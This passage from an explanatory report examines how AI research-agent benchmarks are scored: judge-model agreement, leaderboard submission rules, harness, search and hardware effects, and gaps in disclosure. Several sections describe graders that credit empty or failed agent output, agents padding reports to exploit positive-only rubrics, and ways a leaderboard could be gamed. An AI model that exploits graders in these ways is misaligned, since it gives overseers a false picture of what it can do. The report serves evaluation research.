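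The way researchers ask people matters just as much. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw a judge model's scores and reasoning for ten reports on DeepResearch Bench tasks and marked 97.5% of its verdicts as reasonable. Accepting a plausible verdict is much easier than reaching the same one independently. LiveResearchBench's 100% has a similar problem, since it means every human preference favored one or both of the judge models. Neither figure is comparable with the 71%.

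Narrow questions seem to produce better agreement between judges and people. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 criteria, and all three agreed better with the labels when verdicts were yes or no than when partial credit was possible. The grader for DEEPWEB-BENCH's table cells had a kappa of 0.82 with people. But a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a bad grade if the criteria leave out what matters.

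### Do judge models agree with each other?

DRACO's developers graded the same reports with judges from three companies:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 43.3% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% |
| Google's Gemini agent | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% |
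| OpenAI's agent, using o3 | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% |
| OpenAI's agent, using o4-mini | 41.9% | 25.3% | 41.7% |

A score of 50% is the best in the table when GPT-5.2 is the judge, but close to the worst when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is. A developer can therefore compare its score with a rival's published score only if the same judge graded both.

The ranking of systems changes less from judge to judge than their scores do. *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable across all three judges, which is true of the top four systems but not of the whole list. OpenAI's o3 agent scores five points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini is the judge, but nine points lower when Claude Sonnet is. The two plain Claude models gain 10 and 12 points when the judge changes from Gemini to Claude, and no other system gains more than five. This may be bias toward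 related models, but Perplexity's agent also ran on Claude models and gained only three to five points.

Repeated grading can't detect a mistake that the judge makes every time. DRACO's main judge, Gemini 3 Pro, graded every report five times, and the average scores varied by less than half a point. This shows that its grading is consistent, but it could have made the same mistake all five times.

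*RubricAtlas* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which two judges graded the same 989 reports. They agreed on 85% of more than 81,000 yes-or-no decisions, and one judge's scores were eight points lower on average. But the second judge did not reverse the order of any of the 28 pairs of agents that the first judge scored more than two points apart. Rankings are less reliable when the scores are closer. *Autorubric* (2026) regraded reports from Gemini's and OpenAI's deep-research agents on 65 questions about AI research. The difference between the agents was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge (p = 0.003), but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.22).

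The judges in *Autorubric* disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis, compared with about 15% of criteria about listing items or going into detail. So the grades are least dependable for analysis, which is what most distinguishes a research report from a list of facts.

### When the cited page is wrong

A citation check can show that a report represents its sources accurately, but not that the sources are right. If a local history site gives the wrong year for Ostrum's closure, an agent that repeats the year and cites the site passes the check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a source can also be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that many important claims have no citation because they combine several documents. Its authors instead check whether the wider scientific literature supports a claim.

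Researchers recruited PhD-level specialists to test whether experts could reliably check claims in reports on their own subjects. Some of the claims had known answers. About four-fifths of these were real sentences from reports that the researchers had altered to introduce an error, and the rest were narrow claims with clear support. The experts judged only 60.8% of these test claims correctly, while rejecting every one would have scored about 80%. They were too trusting, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

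The experts were much more accurate in three further rounds, when AI agents challenged the existing labels with evidence and the experts decided whether to change each one. Accuracy rose to 90.9%. The experts' lower accuracy when working alone is a serious problem for the agreement figures above, at least where facts are concerned, because a judge model that agreed perfectly with them would also reproduce their mistakes.

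Automatic checking of this kind is possible but expensive. Four older fact-checking programs, all using GPT-4.1, correctly judged 52% to 59% of the claims in the resulting benchmark. Huang and colleagues built an agent that reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions. Its accuracy was 83% with the same model and 87% with GPT-5. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per claim, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%.

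### Graders that accept bad work

A grader can also give credit for work the agent didn't do. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned nothing on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty response to them as a success. The empty agent scored 38%, higher than a real agent running on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

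The same paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, and the grader should pass only work that succeeded. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven failed the second requirement. For judge models, the checklist includes evidence of accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people, as well as a design that resists attempts to game the judge. Agreement with people on ordinary reports is little evidence of such resistance, because those reports were not written to exploit the judge.

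An agent can exploit a rubric by including everything in its report. If all the criteria are positive, adding another possible cause for the branch's closure can only raise the score. Negative criteria and precision are meant to prevent this, but the negative criteria may not do much in practice. In *RubricAtlas*, the two judges found a listed fault in about 1% of cases or fewer. They agreed 99% of the time, mostly because both kept answering no, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39.

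### A benchmark built by a contestant

Perplexity built DRACO and its own agent came first, but several features of the design reduce the grounds for suspicion. The tasks, rubrics and grading method are public, so anyone can use them to grade another agent's reports. Perplexity wrote the rubrics with 26 specialists and an outside company, The LLM Data Company. The judges came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three scored the newest version of Perplexity's agent 5 to 11 points above the best outside system.

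Two of the selection steps probably worked against Perplexity. It drew the original questions from cases where its users had seemed unhappy or had given the previous answer a thumbs-down. Later, whenever its agent scored above 90% on a task, as happened with about 45% of tasks, the rubric went back to its writer for revision.

The choice of tasks still isn't neutral. The tasks reflect what Perplexity's customers ask, and Perplexity has had a strong incentive to tune its product for those customers. Another company's users might ask for different things. The revision step also used only Perplexity's reports, so the writers adjusted the difficulty to just one of the systems being tested. Perplexity's experts took part in the final review, and an internal study determined which judge produced the headline scores.

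The results support the claim that Perplexity's agent beat the systems tested on these tasks, but not that it beat the best research product each rival was selling. Perplexity's best entry ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was new in February 2026, while the OpenAI agents were versions from June 2025, not the GPT-5.2 version that ChatGPT adopted that same month in 2026. Anthropic did not offer its research mode to outside programs, so Claude competed with only search and code tools.

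Earlier versions of Perplexity's agent ranked third of four deep-research agents on DeepResearch Bench and second of three on LiveDRBench, two benchmarks that Perplexity did not build. They scored well behind OpenAI's agent on both. Those 2025 versions ran on older models, so the 2026 agent may well be better, but DRACO results alone can't show by how much.

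## What does a published score let an outsider check?

To appear on GAIA's public ranking, a developer runs its agent on its own computers and uploads a file containing each question's identifier and the agent's final answer. The *GAIA Leaderboard* also accepts the reasoning behind each answer but does not require it. The leaderboard's software compares the answers with a hidden key and publishes an overall score and a score for each level.

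An earlier version of that software is public on Hugging Face. It checked for repeat submissions only by comparing names, so a developer could try again by renaming its agent. It also divided the number of correct answers by the number of answers in the file, not the number of questions in the test. A file containing only three answers, all correct and one at each level, would have scored 100% unless the maintainers noticed and removed it. Access has since become stricter. In *Request Submission Permission*, on the leaderboard's forum, lliangchen quotes an error message saying that the account "is not authorized to submit on GAIA".

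### What hidden answers protect against

Because the answers are secret, a developer cannot grade its own work generously or adjust its agent until the output matches the answer key. The agent also cannot copy the answers from a website unless someone has leaked them.

But the maintainers see only the final answers, and a person could have helped produce them. GAIA's questions are easy for people, and the *H. pylori* question took its annotator eight minutes. At that speed, one person could answer all the hidden questions in about 40 hours, or replace an agent's twenty most doubtful answers in an afternoon. There is no evidence that anyone on the leaderboard has done this, but the maintainers couldn't tell from the uploaded file.

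Repeated submissions also weaken the secrecy, because a developer that changes one answer and submits again can tell from the new score whether the change was right. Even without such probing, if a developer submits many versions and advertises the best, that score is partly due to luck. The GAIA team puts only the best run of its own agents on the leaderboard, although its paper gives averages where possible. A list of GAIA scores that Steel.dev updated in April 2026 includes four versions of an agent called JoinAI, with scores of 86.71%, 89.04%, 90.03% and 90.7%. The agent may simply have improved, but a reader cannot tell how much its developers learned from the earlier scores.

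Outsiders can't check the hidden answer key either. The developer H2O.ai estimates in *H2O.ai Tops the General AI Assistant Test* that about 5% of GAIA's answers, public and hidden, are wrong or ambiguous. At that rate, about 15 of the hidden questions would have faulty answers, and the record holder from CustomGPT.ai missed only 20 hidden questions.

CustomGPT.ai published more about its 93.36% score on GAIA than the leaderboard requires. In *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), the company reports 281 correct answers out of 301, links to its code, and says that running the models cost about $7,000 over five months of experiments. It also says it blocked the agent from GAIA's own datasets and made it use live tools before submitting any answer. An outsider can look for these restrictions in the code, but cannot confirm that the submitted answers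 came from that version of it. Nor can an outsider tell from the $7,000 total what the winning run cost or how many runs came before it.

The leaderboard's scores for this entry are inconsistent. The scores by level correspond to 91 of 93, 146 of 159 and 43 of 49 correct answers, a total of 280, but the overall score corresponds to 281. CustomGPT.ai reports 44 of 49 at Level 3, which fits the overall score, so the leaderboard's Level 3 score of 87.76% is probably wrong and should be 89.80%. Gemini also appears in CustomGPT.ai's list of models but not in the leaderboard's.

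### OpenAI's deep research and Manus

Developers can also publish GAIA scores without using the leaderboard. When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it reported 67.36% for one attempt per question (pass@1) and 72.57% for "cons@64", which usually means taking the most common answer from 64 attempts. In early March, the startup Monica.Im launched an agent called Manus and claimed on its website a new record at all three GAIA levels (Manus, 2025). *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research* (Liu, 2025) reported the launch on 6 March and cited the company's own website for the claim that Manus had the best performance on GAIA.

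| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best, as listed by OpenAI | 67.92% | 67.44% | 42.31% | 63.64% |
| OpenAI deep research, pass@1 | 74.29% | 69.06% | 47.6% | 67.36% |
| OpenAI deep research, cons@64 | 78.66% | 73.21% | 58.03% | 72.57% |
| Manus, pass@1 | 86.5% | 70.1% | 57.7% | not given |

The 86.5% that people quote for Manus is its score at Level 1, the easiest level. Steel.dev lists it next to OpenAI's overall scores, which makes Manus appear to lead by 19 points.

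**Which questions?** Neither company said whether it had used the public questions or the hidden ones. In OpenAI's case, the scores themselves settle it. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, the public set has 53 questions at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3. Weighting OpenAI's pass@1 scores by these numbers gives

(53 × 74.29 + 86 × 69.06 + 26 × 47.6) / 165 = 67.36,

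which is exactly the published overall score. With the numbers of hidden questions at each level, the result would be 67.18. The cons@64 scores also match the public set (72.57) and not the hidden one (72.42). Hugging Face's *What is GAIA?* likewise describes the 67.36% as a score on the validation set, which is GAIA's name for the public questions.

Manus has no overall score to test in the same way, but H2O.ai states that Manus used the public questions too. If so, its overall score was about 73.4%. That would put it six points, or about ten questions, ahead of OpenAI's pass@1 score and less than a point ahead of OpenAI's cons@64 score. H2O.ai also described its own 75% as matching Manus, which makes sense if Manus scored about 73% overall but not if it scored 86.5%.

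The choice of questions can change a score by a few points. Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again* reports that another agent, Trase, scored 70.3% on the public questions and nearly 67% on the hidden ones. The public questions may have been slightly easier for it, or leaked answers may have helped. Either way, comparing one agent's public score with another's hidden score would be unfair to the second.

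OpenAI's 74.29% at Level 1 can't come from a single pass through the questions, though "pass@1" suggests one. It would mean 39.4 correct answers out of 53, so it must be an average over several passes. Averaging is good practice, but OpenAI did not say how many passes it used. Manus's 86.5% doesn't fit a single pass through those 53 questions either, since 45 correct answers would give 84.9% and 46 would give 86.8%. No whole number of correct answers on the 93 hidden Level 1 questions gives 86.5% either. Manus must have averaged several passes or left some questions out, and it did not say which.

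OpenAI published part of one trace, for a question about a 2012 article in *Scientific Reports*. It hid the last steps and the answer to protect the benchmark. In a footnote, OpenAI said that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online and that it had blocked "several websites or URLs", which it did not list. Manus said that it had tested the same configuration its customers would use, "for reproducibility". This was useful to know, but eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI's?* (2025) reported that Manus was available only by invitation, so few people could try to reproduce its score at the time. OpenAI had opened its agent to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers in late February.

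Manus copied OpenAI's figures from OpenAI's announcement and did not run both agents under the same conditions. It also did not say whether it had blocked the sites with leaked answers, so those answers could account for some of its lead. Manus ran the test itself, although Liu called GAIA a "third-party evaluation system" and other people had written the questions. In *Manus got a high socre on GAIA but not in the leaderboard?*, a thread on GAIA's forum, spongebobb asked where the official entry was. Another user could only suggest that Manus had reported its score on the public questions and never submitted an entry.

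The published figures are decent evidence that Manus did better than OpenAI's agent on GAIA's public questions, mostly at Levels 1 and 3. At Level 2, which has more than half of the questions, the difference was about one question.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Academic papers also often leave out details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model on the same coding benchmark. After an afternoon reading both, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not decide which to cite. The reports used different harnesses, and the official harness had since changed its version label.

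They then examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks and the papers' public code repositories. Eight of the benchmarks test agents. The other four are older, static benchmarks where a model answers questions or writes short programs without a harness. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five applicable fields, and its overall score is the unweighted average.

| Field | What the auditors looked for | Agent papers | Static papers |
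|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, set of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Average** | | **0.38** | **0.66** |

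The GAIA paper scored 0.20, with half marks for identity and harness and nothing for the rest. The paper for the AgentBench benchmark scored 0.70, the highest of the agent papers. It counts failures by type, such as answers in an invalid format or tasks that ran out of turns.

No agent paper got full marks for its harness, mainly because none identified its software environment exactly. Some papers gave a label for a downloadable package, but a maintainer can later attach the same label to different software. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted a digest, a code calculated from the package's contents that changes if the package changes.

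These results cover the papers that introduced the benchmarks, most of them several years old, not the developers who have since announced scores on those benchmarks. The audit also measures how much a paper discloses, not how good the experiment was, so a careful experiment can score badly if it is poorly reported. One auditor went through the papers once, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that a second auditor could reasonably raise or lower two or three scores.

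Some of the scoring decisions are hard to defend. The paper for MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for cost because it reported the computing used for training. The paper for SWE-bench, an agent benchmark, also reported training time but got zero because it did not give the cost of running the models. If MBPP had also got zero, the average for static papers would have been about 0.59 instead of 0.66, still well above the average for agent papers.

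The finding that no agent paper reported running costs is also uncertain, because the auditor scored two of the eight papers from their abstracts and repositories after the web versions failed to load. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) was one of the two. Its abstract mentions experiments with different amounts of computing resources, so the full paper could well include cost figures that the auditor missed.

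The agent papers averaged lower than the other papers because they reported cost, failures, and the exact version and set of tasks less well. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which only the agent papers had to fill in, pulled those papers' average down. But the agent papers averaged 0.44 on that field, and without it their overall average would fall to 0.36.

### When no two scores share a harness

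Full disclosure would let readers see how two tests differed, but it would not make the results comparable. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier results from nine models on nine agent benchmarks. Only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the models with the same harness. On the other seven, ranking even four of the models from published scores would have meant comparing across harnesses.

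Kapoor and colleagues also found that some model providers replace a model with a different version under the same name, without notice. An accurate model name may therefore not identify the version a developer tested. The date of the run helps because a reader can compare it with any announcements from the provider.

### Why developers withhold details, and what they could still publish

The best reason for withholding a trace is that it can reveal the answer. OpenAI gave this reason for hiding the end of its example, and GAIA's maintainers ask people not to repost even the public questions. But a developer can share traces privately with a benchmark's maintainers. GAIA's software already saved each uploaded file in an internal dataset, so its maintainers could have required traces without exposing any answers.

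Meta's *Gaia2 Evaluation* instructs developers to upload traces with the scores they submit to Gaia2's leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE*, the software automatically records tool calls, responses, timing and the model's reasoning. Developers can already see the solutions to the scenarios they submit results on, so the traces reveal little new about the test. The drawback is that developers can also tune their agents to those scenarios.

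Trade secrets are another likely reason. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch*, which describes a 24-hour attempt to reproduce OpenAI's results, notes that the company "didn't disclose much" about its harness. The harness is part of what OpenAI sells, so its reluctance to publish it is understandable. A developer can still publish a cryptographic digest of its prompts and code. Nobody can read the prompts from the digest, but a tester who later gets access to them under a confidentiality agreement can use it to confirm that they are the ones behind the published score. The list of tools, the step limit and the number of attempts would help a competitor much less than the prompts would.

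CustomGPT.ai warns that nobody can repeat its result exactly, because web pages, model outputs and tool availability vary. This is true of any agent that uses the live web, and it makes dates and records more useful.

Leaving out cost is harder to excuse. Moghadasi and Ghaderi speculate that researchers do so because it makes their results look expensive. Claims about efficiency mean little without cost figures. Red Cell Partners says that Trase spent roughly a hundredth as much per query as its competitors, but OpenAI, for example, reported no cost with its GAIA results to compare.

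Often, though, the omission may be an oversight. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers, only missing ones, and they recommend that harnesses save the details automatically. They wrote additions of about 30 lines each that do this for two open-source agents. A developer with trade secrets and a secret answer key to protect could still publish everything in this table:

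| What to disclose | What an outsider could then check |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version, set of questions and number attempted | Whether two scores cover the same questions |
| Scores by level, with the overall average | Whether the figures add up |
| Attempts per question and how they were combined | Whether one agent had more chances |
| All full runs and submissions, not just the best | Whether the developer picked a lucky result |
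| Model versions, settings and dates | Whether a model has changed since |
| Tools, limits and blocked sites, with digests of prompts and code | Whether a later test uses the same agent |
| Version of the grader and the judge model, if any | Whether the same rules produced both scores |
| Tokens, time and money per run | Whether a higher score came from higher spending |
| Any human help during the run | Whether the agent did the work alone |
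| Number of failures of each type | Whether the agent failed or its tools did |

A developer may have to keep its list of blocked sites private, because the list would show people where to find leaked answers. The developer can still state how many sites it blocked and give the list to the benchmark's maintainers. Outsiders would also find it difficult to verify whether people helped the agent, but a statement about this is still useful because a false one would be a clear lie, whereas a developer that says nothing has made no claim.

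Leaderboards could require most of this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that maintainers accept a standard file of details with each score, show which fields are missing, and group entries that used the same tasks and harness, none of which requires running a model. Adyen goes further on its *DABStep Leaderboard*, which covers a benchmark of data-analysis tasks. It lists every new entry as unvalidated until its staff have worked with the developer to confirm how the agent got its results. They attempted this only for top-ten entries and have stopped taking new requests while they prepare the benchmark's next version.

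## How much of a score is due to the model, and how much to the software around it?

Disclosing everything in that table would tell readers which harness produced a score, but not how much the harness affected the score. Measuring that effect requires running one model in several harnesses and keeping the rest of the test the same. A team led from Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) partly to make such comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues used it to test nine models on nine benchmarks in web research, programming, science and customer service. The tests included 21,730 attempts at individual tasks and cost about $40,000.

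All the attempts went through one test runner. To work with it, an agent's code needs only one function that takes a task and returns an answer. Each task gets its own isolated environment, often a separate virtual machine. Another layer of software translates requests into each model provider's format, so a tester can change the model without changing the harness, or the reverse.

HAL therefore standardizes the testing but not the agents. For most benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues used a harness that other researchers had written for that kind of task. They also wrote a "generalist" harness that uses the same tools and prompts on every benchmark.

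### One model, two harnesses

Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning effort appears twice in Princeton University's GAIA table, which covers the 165 public questions with one run per entry. It scored 64.24% (106 correct answers) with the HAL Generalist Agent harness and 35.76% (59) with HF Open Deep Research, according to HAL's page on the model, *Claude-3.7 Sonnet High (February 2025)*. HF Open Deep Research grew out of Hugging Face's 24-hour attempt to reproduce OpenAI's deep research. The two runs cost about the same, so the gap is not simply due to more spending on computation.

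Other models reacted differently to the same change. These scores come from the GAIA table, HAL's page on *HF Open Deep Research* and its current home page:

| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | HF Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high effort | 68.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 58.2% | 47.9% |
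| o4-mini, high effort | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | 57.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more than half its score in the research harness, while GPT-4.1 scored about the same in both. Because the choice of harness affects some models more than others, o4-mini at high effort beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 20 points in one harness and loses to it by 10 in the other. A reader who saw results from only one harness would draw a confident conclusion about which of the two models is better, but the other harness's results would support the opposite conclusion.

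Some of these gaps may come from faults. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when a provider temporarily refuses requests, a harness can fail without reporting an error, and the test runner then records a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4 moved in the opposite direction from the other Claude models, and with only one run in each harness, we can't tell from the scores whether it suits the research harness or something broke. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap of 47 questions is far too large to be luck.

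The generalist harness, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's GAIA score by 28 points, did worse than a specialized harness on coding tasks. On a 50-task version of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 24% with the generalist harness and 54% with SWE-Agent, which was written for editing code. Kapoor and colleagues found that SWE-Agent did better in 11 of 12 such comparisons. On a benchmark of tasks on real websites, Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which operates the browser through automation software, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

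HAL's conditions were not perfectly equal either. Its "high" setting gave Claude models 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning, but OpenAI does not disclose what "high" means for its models. HAL also used an older interface for OpenAI's models, which the paper lists as a limitation. The leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 attempts, but Kapoor and colleagues have paused adding new models to work on reliability, so HAL is now better evidence about how harnesses affect scores than about which model leads.

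### What the agent remembers between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so an agent must work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the same set of games was 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

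The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. Suppose GPT-6 Astra works out in its private reasoning that a blue tile rotates the board and that three presses will line up the exit. It presses the tile once, and the harness sends back the new position.

In the Standard harness, the private reasoning is gone by then, and the model has only the notes it chose to write and a record of earlier moves. If it wrote only "pressed blue tile", it has to work out the rotation again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a second loss in the official harness as it stood in July. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model could also lose the record of what it had seen and done early in the game.

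The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's service. One keeps the model's private reasoning available to it at the next request, although ARC Prize can't read that reasoning. The other, compaction, condenses a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both features on, the model still has access to its earlier conclusion that two more presses will line up the exit.

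The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, so part of the difference between them could be due to effort. ARC Prize ran every setting in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
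| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Switching harnesses at the same model settings changes the score by 36 to 81 points. Reasoning effort appears to matter enormously with one harness and hardly at all with the other. At its weakest setting, the model scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than its best score with the Standard harness.

Oddly, in the bottom two rows of the Standard column, the score with no reasoning is twice the score with a little. This is possibly because a model with no private reasoning has to do its thinking in the visible text, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize does not test this. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize also uses a single run without averaging, so differences of a point or two within the Provider Adapter column mean little.

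OpenAI had earlier reported the same effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on both features, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in blaming a low score on the harness, but ARC Prize, which does not, found an even larger effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

### The search engine and the search budget

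When an agent looks things up, its search engine is part of the system, just as its memory is. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one service, ran BrowseComp, keeping the model fixed and varying the search engine. In OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026), Claude Opus 5 at high effort, with up to 25 turns to search, scored 89.0% with Perplexity's search engine, 86.3% with Parallel's and 82.2% with Exa's.

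The three scores cover different numbers of the 1,266 questions: 573 with Perplexity, 820 with Parallel and 567 with Exa. If one sample had more hard questions than another, some of the difference in scores would come from the questions and not the search engine. Perplexity's lead over Parallel could also be due to chance, because Parallel's 86.3% falls just inside the 95% confidence range that OpenRouter gives for the Perplexity score (86.2% to 91.3%). Chance is a less likely explanation for the lead over Exa.

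The best search engine for one model may also be less effective with another. Parallel came second with Claude Opus 5 but last with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model. Luna scored 74.0% with Perplexity, 68.4% with Exa and 56.0% with Parallel, although the Perplexity figure is based on only 100 questions.

The number of turns had a much larger effect than the engine. With Perplexity's engine throughout, two of the models scored as follows:

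| Search budget | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 35.8% | 46.3% |
| 5 turns | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| 25 turns | 89.0% | 82.4% |

On BrowseComp, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by 10 points with one turn, but Opus leads by nearly 7 with 25 turns. Both results could be correct. A company that wants quick answers from a single search might reasonably choose Sol, and one that wants thorough research might choose Opus. The claim that Opus is better at BrowseComp is true only above a certain number of turns, and few announcements state how many were allowed.

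OpenRouter's agents saw only the excerpts that the search engine returned and couldn't open the pages or run code, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of complete agents. In OpenAI's own BrowseComp comparison, Opus scored 90.8% and Sol 90.4%. In OpenRouter's limited setup, Opus came within two points of its score in OpenAI's comparison, while Sol fell eight points short of its own. A reader who saw only OpenAI's comparison would think the two models were equally good at this kind of search.

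OpenRouter's customers can choose among these engines and budgets, and they pay more for longer searches. The company therefore benefits if readers conclude that the options matter and that more searching is worth the price. That conclusion is still plausible, because BrowseComp excludes questions that a few simple searches could answer. The smaller differences between engines deserve more caution, especially since all the engines searched the live web. A fixed corpus such as the one in *BrowseComp-Plus* would at least give every engine the same pages to search.

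### The computer underneath

Even with the same model, harness and tasks, the score can depend on how much memory the agent's computer has. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of problems with the machines.

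Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends how much of each to give every task. Anthropic had treated that amount as a strict limit, so a brief spike in memory use was enough to shut down the container. The official leaderboard used a system that allowed such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six limits, from the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The share of tasks that failed because of the machines fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points (p < 0.01). The two changes did not happen together:

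- Between the recommended amounts and three times as much, machine failures fell to 2.1% but the success rate barely moved. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.
- Beyond three times the recommended amounts, machine failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The agent could now use methods that had previously been impossible, such as installing large software packages or running tests that needed a lot of memory.

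A memory limit can therefore favor one model over another. On a statistical fitting task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and finish. Both approaches work when the container has plenty of memory.

The six-point difference is between the two extremes, and few testers would choose either. Across the moderate range of limits, scores varied by just under 2 points. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, providing five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. The effect is probably smaller still for agents that mostly read web pages, though time limits and slow connections can affect such agents too. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, possibly because its service responds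 more slowly when busy, but it did not measure this properly.

Anthropic recommends skepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their setups. This advice also applies to Anthropic's own announcements. Developers rarely mention memory limits, and even a full description of the harness would not include them.

### Dividing up the credit

One can calculate a single number for how much of a score comes from the model, but that number depends heavily on which models and harnesses are in the comparison.

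*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, uses a standard method. It splits the variation in scores into a part for the model, a part for the harness, a part for their interaction (whether a harness suits some models better than others) and a part for differences between repeated runs. Without repeated runs, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction.

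Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, both at high effort, average 52.6 on GAIA across HAL's two harnesses. Claude's average is 2.6 points below that, and the generalist harness's average is 6.8 points above it. If these two effects simply added, Claude would score 56.8 in the generalist harness. It actually scored 64.2, and the 7.4-point difference is the interaction between model and harness.

Each part's share of the variation comes from squaring its effects and adding them up over the four scores. The model accounts for 6%, the harness for 43% and the interaction for 51%. *MedicalHarness* adds the harness and interaction figures to get a "harness share" of 94%.

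Now replace o4-mini with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much weaker model. Claude's scores and the harnesses stay the same, but the model's share rises from 6% to 54%. The harness did not become less important to Claude. The two models are simply further apart, so more of the variation now lies between them. (With one run per entry, some chance variation is mixed into all of these shares.)

This largely explains why two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in a shared harness called Terminus-2 and in its own developer's harness (Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's), with three attempts at each of 6,627 tasks. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1.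 The gap between the best and worst harnesses was 0.087, about a fifth as large.

Zhang and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them at 45.9%, rose to 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

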